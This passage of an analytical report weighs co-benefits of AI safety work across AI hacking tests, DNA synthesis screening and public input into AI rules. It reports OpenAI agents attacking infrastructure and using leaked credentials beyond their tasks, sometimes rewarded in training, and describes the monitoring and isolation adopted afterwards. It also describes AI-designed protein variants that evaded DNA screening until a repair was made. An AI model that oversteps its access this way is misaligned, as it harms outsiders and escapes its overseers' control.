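Defenders of testing can argue that the danger would have appeared anyway, and they have good evidence from May, when OpenAI's agents misbehaved in ordinary training. One agent needed files it couldn't reach for a spreadsheet task and tried to attack Artifactory to get them. Later that month, agents in unrelated research work used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that such behaviour grew more common during training, where it sometimes earned the agents a reward. If nobody had run hacking tests, people might first have discovered the same behaviour in a customer's network. One of the investigators, writing on the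 blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and fears there may not be another.

But the tests created conditions that ordinary users rarely meet. The testers switched off filters, some tasks had no solution, and OpenAI let agents work on a problem for far longer than its products allow. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its released products reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, but the claims are plausible, and they imply that much of the damage would not have happened in ordinary use in 2026.

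The damage therefore counts against safety work under the rule that side harms must be included. In the formula, it lowers C, the additional co-benefit. It can also be weighed against whatever the tests prevented later, but the people harmed did not choose to run the tests.

Most of the harm was also avoidable. Anthropic could have checked whether the machines were online, and OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June. The tests would still have revealed agents that break rules, since OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service in June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The companies' behaviour weakens this argument, because they may have needed a real victim before they took the warning seriously. OpenAI restarted the tests despite that evidence, and Anthropic looked through its records only after another company's agents had attacked an outsider.

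None of the three organisations puts a price on the damage. The known losses seem small beside the roughly $1.85 billion that charitable funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026, but they are a poor guide to the risk. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have reached everyone who used the project. A fair estimate of the tests' costs would include the chance of that, and the funders of a test should be prepared to compensate outsiders it harms.

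### How testing changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's AI incident database, also reports a temporary halt in training. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model and moved its weights to restricted storage.

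OpenAI has since put high-risk agents in stronger isolation, with two independent layers of network controls and no route to the open internet. It is also extending a system in which AI models read the agents' reasoning and actions and alert staff. If the staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An alert helps only if the team acts on it, and OpenAI failed to do that in June.

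AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

Outside scrutiny has also increased, though it is still voluntary. Anthropic and AISI both plan independent reviews by METR. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's planned remedies would work, work that could take weeks or months. The August investigation was much narrower and did not cover OpenAI's remedies.

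Tighter containment also has a drawback for defenders. Criminals have internet access, so a model that can't download a tool or look up a flaw during a test may score well below what it could do in their hands. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic by letting agents reach some parts of the internet and blocking the rest. Anthropic has asked the field to discuss how much realism is worth the risk to outsiders.

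## Biosecurity: screening, model safeguards and defences against any pathogen

Criminals attack computers every day, so repairing hospital software can prevent harm within weeks. Deliberate biological attacks are rare, and most of the harm that biosecurity funders want to prevent has never happened. The size of the co-benefit depends heavily on which measures they fund, because some would also protect people from ordinary diseases while others would help only if someone tried to misuse biology.

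People who worry about AI fund or promote six main measures:

| Measure | How it works | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | The developer trains a model to refuse dangerous biological questions and runs filters that block them | People who would get further with AI than without it |
| Synthesis screening | A DNA supplier checks each order and each customer | Anyone who needs made-to-order DNA to cause harm, with or without AI |
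| Wastewater monitoring | Laboratories test sewage for genetic traces of disease | Outbreaks of any origin |
| Clean indoor air | Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or disable germs in the air | Any airborne disease, including flu |
| Protective equipment | Masks and respirators keep germs away from the wearer | Any airborne disease |
| Fast vaccines | Researchers develop a general method in advance and adapt it to a new pathogen | Any pathogen that the method suits |

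Model safeguards depend on the most uncertain assumption, that AI helps people create dangerous pathogens more than a search engine does. If it doesn't, a model's refusal to answer prevents nothing. Synthesis screening doesn't need that assumption, since a supplier can stop a dangerous order however the customer came up with it. But screening only helps if somebody places such an order, so it can't stop a virus that spreads from bats to people.

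The other four measures help whether an outbreak starts in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. Infected people shed traces of many viruses into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill, so a health agency that tests sewage regularly can notice an outbreak early, though this only helps if officials then act. Air filters work even sooner, because nobody has to identify the germ first. Respirators, which seal against the face, let nurses and power station staff keep working during an outbreak if somebody has stored enough of them. Researchers who have already tested a vaccine method can insert a new virus's genetic information and start trials without designing the whole vaccine from scratch.

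Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks DNA screening is necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

AI protein design tools could contribute directly to these defences by producing molecules that capture a pathogen for testing or attach to a virus as a treatment. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that some groups have already made such molecules for flu and for the virus that causes Covid. These benefits come from more capable AI, though, so they aren't co-benefits of safety spending.

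### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI models outperform virologists with doctorates on written questions about laboratory procedures. But laboratory work also takes practice and manual skill, which a written test can't measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

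The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations, so the trial comes closer to measuring what AI could do for a novice than what a company's product would allow.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect on completion.

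The partial results look somewhat better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it is possible that AI makes no difference or slightly lowers the success rate. They put the probability that it helps at 85.5 percent. They had not originally planned this analysis but added it because so few people had finished the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

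The estimate also implies a limit on what safeguards could achieve. If AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, about 30 percent of the successes among people who use it would not have happened otherwise (1 − 1/1.42), and even perfect safeguards could prevent only those. The share would be 62 percent at the top of the interval and zero at the bottom, so the trial settles little. These percentages are also not estimates for real attacks, which differ greatly from a laboratory exercise.

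The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. The models often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the participants with AI found AI less useful as the weeks went by.

Better models could fix some of these faults, and the trial tested models from the middle of 2025. There doesn't seem to be a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. What developers and institutes have reported since then is mostly tests on computers and expert judgement:

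- In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on DNA screening. It sees "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has kept people from obtaining biological weapons will become much less of a barrier. The letter asks for rules that would bind DNA suppliers and not AI companies, so signing it cost them little.
- Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, point to tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release by the biosecurity group SecureBio. They conclude that many current ways of screening DNA orders may be inadequate against AI agents unless suppliers update them. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, works on DNA security.
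- SecureBio also reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which it describes as the first outside review of its kind. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists it next to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which finds that plenty of hurdles remain for would-be attackers but quotes an expert who expects much greater risk within a year unless somebody intervenes.

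These reports give reason to expect more uplift than the 2025 trial found, but they don't show how much more. And Monrad and colleagues' warning is about getting past a supplier's checks, a different problem from growing cells. A donor who wants proof of uplift before paying for model safeguards still doesn't have it, and it may come too late, because a new trial takes months and the models keep changing.

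Safeguards also hinder honest users, because a student who wants to grow cells may ask some of the same questions as a person planning an attack. The trial's AI group learned to grow cells about six days sooner, and a filter that refused those questions would have removed that gain. To estimate the loss from such refusals, an analyst would need developers' records of how often their filters block legitimate research.

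### A weakness in DNA screening

A scientist who needs a long piece of DNA can order it from a company, which delivers within days. Before the company makes the DNA, its software compares the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, staff check who the customer is and whether the stated research makes sense, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains.

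This comparison works only if a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database. In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could get around the comparison. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and different sequences can fold into similar shapes, much as a paraphrase changes a sentence's words but keeps its meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used such tools to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. They tested whether DNA suppliers' software would recognise these versions.

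The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed. Horvitz had prepared the test for a workshop at an AI safety summit in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then in charge of biosecurity at the White House's National Security Council, attended the workshop and advised against distributing the paper.

Horvitz treated the weakness as a "zero day", a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. He consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed a procedure from computer emergency response teams. In deciding who could safely be told, the group included people who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since secrecy would not have kept the information from them. The group released a preprint in December 2024, and *Science* published the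 full study in October 2025, two years after the first test. The delay gave the participating companies time to repair their software, though it may have left other suppliers unaware of the problem.

For that study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four DNA companies and tested altered versions of a range of dangerous proteins. They found that the existing software could not reliably detect these versions, and they developed repairs. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives the detection rate after the repair as 97 percent. The improvement was clearly large, although the 2023 result is not directly comparable because it covered a single toxin.

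*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) later tested four of the repaired tools on a harder task, recognising fragments of altered sequences. The test used 5,505 sequences that should raise an alarm and 1,036 that should not. Two tools worked well without further changes on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

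Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current AI tools may be unable to make a protein that still works and is different enough to escape the repaired screening software. They expect this protection to weaken as the design tools improve. Software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of checking what it looks like, might replace today's screening tools, but nobody has a version ready for use. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also predicts that list-based screening will miss more AI-generated threats over time.

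### Who paid for the repair and who uses it

Horvitz and Wittmann work for Microsoft. The other contributors included staff of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, several makers of screening software, a British university and IBBIS, an international biosecurity initiative. Microsoft's account lists no budget or outside funder, so the participants' employers probably bore much of the cost. If so, charitable funders of AI safety can't count the repair as a return on their grants.

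According to the *Science* paper, the team both developed and deployed its repairs, so the participating companies seem to have adopted them. It is much less clear how far the repairs have spread beyond those companies. Sentinel Bio aims for 90 percent of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, which suggests that many could not do so in 2026.

This repair is still the clearest candidate for a co-benefit in biosecurity, because it began with concern about AI and protects people even if AGI never arrives. But the weakness came from AI tools, so the repair mostly restored protection that better software had eroded. Other researchers might also have found the weakness a year or two later, which would shrink the additional benefit. The repair's value also depends on how likely someone would have been to exploit the weakness successfully, and nobody has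 a good estimate of that.

### Screening rules in late 2026

A supplier that doesn't screen its orders gains little from repaired software. Since 2024, the United States has required life sciences researchers with federal funding to use suppliers that screen, under a government framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

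*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes a new US policy on synthetic DNA and RNA. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy these materials from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software verified by the standards agency NIST, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified screening software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

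The old framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. NIST will now test suppliers and their software by trying to fool them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NTI mainly objects that the policy doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but thinks the minimum length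 leaves a loophole. Gronvall points out that the new requirements don't apply to benchtop machines already in use. The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy those machines back or exchange them.

Congress could close most of these gaps. The Senate bill S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that a related House bill from August went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

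The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation on systematic screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. American rules may influence suppliers there before local governments do. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions for selling to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. A European supplier that wants orders from federally funded American laboratories will need certification regardless of the law at home, but it could still sell unscreened DNA to other customers.

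### What screening costs

The companies that screen orders already pay for it. Jason Gammack, who heads a synthetic DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. A competitor that skips these checks may win the order. Gammack therefore asks for national rules with real penalties. His company would benefit from rules that bind its competitors, but he is right about the incentive, and the new policy's preamble makes the same point.

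Most of the delay comes from false alarms. Genes from a dangerous organism are often harmless on their own, and *Beyond sequence similarity* lists flagging them unnecessarily as one of the problems with current methods. In one study of BLAST, a standard tool for comparing sequences, an average of 34 percent of results wrongly indicated a pathogen or toxin, so a supplier that relied on BLAST alone would investigate many innocent customers.

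Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms, because almost every customer is honest. Suppose suppliers receive one million orders, one of them malicious, and their software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff then have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one. Making the software less sensitive reduces this work but also lets more dangerous orders through. Wittmann and colleagues' retest found tools with both faults.

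Partial screening also loses some of its value because, even if 80 percent of suppliers screen, a malicious buyer may look for one that doesn't. Sentinel Bio therefore wants policies and public statements to leave outsiders unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Its 2030 plan also calls for keeping access cheap and easy for legitimate customers, which will be difficult if governments extend screening to ever shorter sequences.

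### How much of this AI safety can claim

Most of the measures with the most certain benefits did not come from concern about AI. Health agencies tested sewage for polio long before modern AI, and many of them began looking for the coronavirus in 2020. Because of Covid, governments also paid for fast vaccines, and schools and offices became concerned about ventilation. Britain's Biological Security Strategy of 2023 set out plans to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks in general. An AI safety advocate who counts all the illness that clean air and early detection could prevent is mostly counting benefits that would have occurred without AI safety work.

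In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, and companies began taking steps against the misuse of synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, date the first DNA screening software for voluntary use to the mid-2000s. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, later funded better software. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks compares the version it was developing for IARPA to a malware detector for DNA.

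The 2026 policy also had political support for reasons other than AI. The order behind it was about the safety of biological research, and Hopkins traces the support for screening to security concerns in both parties, backing from industry and biosecurity incidents. AI did add to the pressure. The government's AI Action Plan calls screening a critical safeguard, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes, and the heads of the largest AI companies lobbied for it in their open letter. It seems fair to credit concern about AI with repairing the software and perhaps with bringing new rules forward a little, but not with screening as a whole.

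By contrast, AI developers would have little reason to build model safeguards without concern about AI, so nearly all of the safeguards' benefit is additional. But that benefit depends on uplift, which the best available trial could not confirm.

Charitable money for biosecurity is harder to classify. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have more than doubled in 2026, and fear of AI may have caused part of the increase. But if the foundation counted the results of these grants as benefits of AI safety work, it would have to add the extra $85 million or more to K, the cost side of the formula. Without the grants, a health department might still have bought some of the same air filters or sewage tests a few years later.

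Donors can be more confident that their money is additional where nobody else is doing the work. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines. The new American policy gives manufacturers a reason to build safeguards into the machines they sell from now on, but much less reason to secure those already in laboratories.

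## Public participation in AI policy

AI safety work might also help societies make better decisions about AI, which would be valuable whether or not AGI arrives. Some people who make this claim want to ask the public what rules AI systems should follow. Others mean AI tools that help people deliberate about any subject, or sources of shared facts for legislators, such as expert reports, incident reporting and transparency laws.

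Each of these forms of public participation should be judged by whether it improved a decision. Participants may enjoy a discussion and learn from it, but policy stays the same if nobody acts on what they say.

Public input seems to have worked for the American rules on allocating donated kidneys. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the system of the early 2000s took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and whether it gave enough weight to medical urgency. Many rounds of public consultation over 20 years led to a new algorithm that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

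### Mini-publics

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to discuss a question and make recommendations. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. Organisers usually invite people at random, then draw the members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. The members hear from experts and campaigners, talk in small groups and vote on their advice to whoever convened them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) names France, Canada and Iceland as countries that have used large assemblies for important national decisions.

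The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" that explains both the appeal of mini-publics and their main weakness. A democracy can't easily give everyone an equal voice, involve as many people as possible and have them think carefully before they decide, all at once. An election achieves the first two but involves little deliberation. Anyone can join an online forum and argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A mini-public gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but it leaves out nearly everyone else.

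Choosing the members of a citizens' assembly by lot doesn't guarantee a good result. Tessler and colleagues describe the research on these assemblies as mixed. Some studies find that members' opinions move closer together, others find that they move apart, and the decisions can turn out better or worse.

Public bodies have begun to consult people about AI itself. In 2025 the technology office of Washington, D.C., deployed an online platform called Deliberation.io. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of AI that supports public discussion. An online platform is not a mini-public if its users choose themselves. But a city has an advantage over an AI company because it can write residents' advice into public rules. The platform improved policy only if the city did that. Such consultations also needn't depend on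 AI safety money, since a government can pay for its own.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented company exercise was a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles, the "constitution", and the model learns to prefer answers that fit them. In the experiment, members of the public supplied the principles instead.

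For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the researchers made everyone vote on about 30 statements before adding their own. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and anything offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275 statements.

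*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contains the objection that this is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. Huang and colleagues had tried to prevent that with a measure called group-aware consensus (GAC). Software sorted the participants into groups that voted alike, and it found two. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of people who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

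GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 95 percent support in group A and 60 percent in group B scores 0.57. One with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. If group A is much larger, the first statement may have more supporters overall, but only the second would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

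This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to the objection, because it protects a minority only if the software recognises that minority as a group. With two groups, 30 people who feel strongly about something but otherwise vote like their neighbours have almost no effect on the score.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and tended to describe what a model should do more than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was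 real, while the other model refused to answer.

Because the constitution was the only difference, this is unusually clean evidence that public input can change how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle conflicts between principles, although people disagree most about those conflicts. They also had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated this.

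Both were research models, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. The experiment therefore changed a small but real decision. Anthropic might have thought of the principle without asking anyone, but Huang and colleagues found that its existing constitution had no specific focus on accessibility, so the change plausibly would not have happened without the experiment.

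### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI began by funding outside trials of democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000, and nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for them. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports the results, which are most useful as a list of practical problems.

Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a company that consults people once may act on views they no longer hold. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition software transcribed local languages badly, which made it harder to use what participants had said.

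Other results were encouraging. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI models that over 72 percent of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, including on vaccine information. But in every session the team met a few people who thought an AI assistant should never be stopped from answering a question, and the majority outvoted them.

OpenAI reported no change to its models as a result of the grants. The work of its Collective Alignment team, which it set up to build public input into its systems, has had more effect. That work concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's document defining how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes some of the February 2025 changes to the document to pilot studies with about 1,000 people, although the participants were not yet broadly representative.

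OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published six months later, describes a larger effort. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

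Two limitations weaken the 80 percent figure. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, so participants could only judge cases the company had thought of. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, rather than because the Model Spec reflects what they want.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), one adopted change concerned political content, and OpenAI rejected proposals on tailored political content and on erotica.

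The Model Spec covers products that people use, so this exercise clearly meets the first half of the test. It is harder to tell whether it meets the second half. OpenAI didn't ask the participants afterward whether its proposals matched what they had meant, and it also changes the document in response to other feedback, so it might have made similar edits anyway. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in this kind of consultation.

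### Who decides, who asks and who answers

Critics can object that all these exercises give the public no power. Anthropic and OpenAI can take the advice they like, ignore the rest, and point to the consultation when somebody criticises their rules. Defenders can reply that many citizens' assemblies are also advisory, and that OpenAI published its data, so outsiders can check how its decisions compare with what people said.

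Making public votes binding might not improve decisions. OpenAI's participants judged each answer separately and had no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people used the same feature. The company says the study was not designed to consider the risk of large-scale, targeted political persuasion. If OpenAI was right to reject tailored political content because of that risk, treating the public's ranking as final would have led to a worse decision. But a company could use this argument to excuse almost any refusal, and OpenAI has a stake in the outcome. A review by an independent body that publishes its reasons would be more convincing than an internal one.

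The choice of questions limits the public's influence even more. Both companies asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether it was ready for release, how fast to develop the next one, or who should pay for the damage it causes. Huang and colleagues discarded the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity because no constitution could give the model that ability. That was sensible for their experiment, but a city or parliament could have considered whether the law should require it. A company can partly address this problem by letting participants add topics, as Polis does. Questions about release, pace and liability have to come from a government or someone else who is free to ask them.

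The samples were also unrepresentative. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because they had submitted unusable statements in a pilot. In March 2023 only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public, including many people whom AI will affect even if they never choose to use it. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Some of the grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how the models behaved.

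Still, without these exercises a small number of employees would have written the rules alone, so even a skewed sample of 1,000 people adds some outside input. Organisers could improve the exercises at moderate cost by choosing participants at random, paying them and giving them time to learn about the subject. Huang and colleagues recommend more education and more time for deliberation in communities that know little about AI.

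### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Both companies' participants voted, ranked and wrote comments alone, without really deliberating. Deliberation takes time and good facilitators, so some researchers want AI to do part of the work.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It helps a small group write a statement that all its members can support on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

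1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph that gives an opinion and usually a reason.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. Another model, called a reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the members the winning drafts.
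5. The members rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members rank those and choose between the old winner and the new one.

The counting method has a property called independence of clones, which means nearly identical drafts can't split the vote and let a less popular one win. One question takes about 15 minutes.

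To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The researchers trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. It was usually longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed it more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

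The human mediators the AI beat were ordinary participants with brief training, and they had to write their statements without a round of criticism, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. A professional mediator who can ask people what they really care about has a considerable advantage over someone who can only read five paragraphs. But most groups could never afford a professional, and the AI drafts its statement in seconds.

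The round of criticism helped too. Across three sets of experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which some of the new drafts ignored the criticisms. The groups ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

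Tessler and colleagues also measured how divided the groups were, using the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60, and an evenly split group scores zero. Groups became less divided after using the machine but not after simply exchanging opinions. The researchers found the same pattern in a "virtual citizens' assembly", for which the Sortition Foundation recruited a representative sample of people in Britain.

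### Agreement and better decisions

None of these groups had a decision to make, so the experiments can't pass the first half of the test. Even if they had, the second half would be a problem, because five people can agree on a bad policy. Agreement is still useful to a committee that needs a text everyone will sign. A trial could settle the matter by giving real committees the same question, letting only some of them use the machine, and later checking their decisions against costs or outcomes that everyone accepts as relevant.

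*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. This would be unfair to them, because the system would count everyone's vote equally but guess some of their votes wrongly. Members can try to correct these errors through their own rankings and criticisms, although they can only rank the drafts they see. After the criticisms, the system also tends to give disproportionate weight to minority opinions, which some people will regard as protection for the minority and others as bias.

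BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. When people deliberate through the software, they write to it and never have to answer a neighbour's question. Shy people may prefer this, and nobody can dominate by talking the most. But people in an assembly learn that their opponents have reasons, and reading a polished group statement may be a poor substitute for hearing them. The sensible compromise is to let an assembly use the software for drafting after its members have talked.

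AI safety research deserves only a small share of the credit for whatever these tools achieve. The methods overlap somewhat, since alignment researchers use reward models to train AI systems on people's preferences, but the Habermas Machine mainly applies language models' skill with text. The original ran on Chinchilla, which is small and dated by current standards, and anyone with access to a newer model could build a version without a safety grant.

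### Agents that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine requires people to write down their opinions each time it is used. In November 2026, Anthis and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that interview a person once and then argue on that person's behalf. The researchers hope such agents could take part in many more policy discussions than people have time for.

They first developed the system with simulated people. A language model invented life stories for 368 characters, and agents representing them discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents. Of 1,000 discussions, 916 produced a rule requiring human approval for some kinds of action, while only 35 produced one protecting an agent that reports a problem. The characters agreed suspiciously easily, so every discussion ended at the first opportunity.

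To create real disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets. Each group had to divide 100 percent of a budget among four priorities. On cybersecurity, for example, these were defending computer systems with AI, making companies pay when criminals use their AI, certifying products, and giving people better tools to protect themselves. An agent's influence was the similarity between its character's preferred budget and the group's final one:

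similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences on the four priorities)

If a character wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. In a second experiment, where every agent ran on a Google model, the final budget was about 6 points more similar to what a character wanted when that character had an agent in the discussion than when it had none. Moving from the shortest messages to the longest increased the similarity by about 3.4 points by itself, and moving from the most cooperative instructions to the least increased it by another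 3. People who learned this would have an incentive to tell their agents to write long messages and cooperate less.

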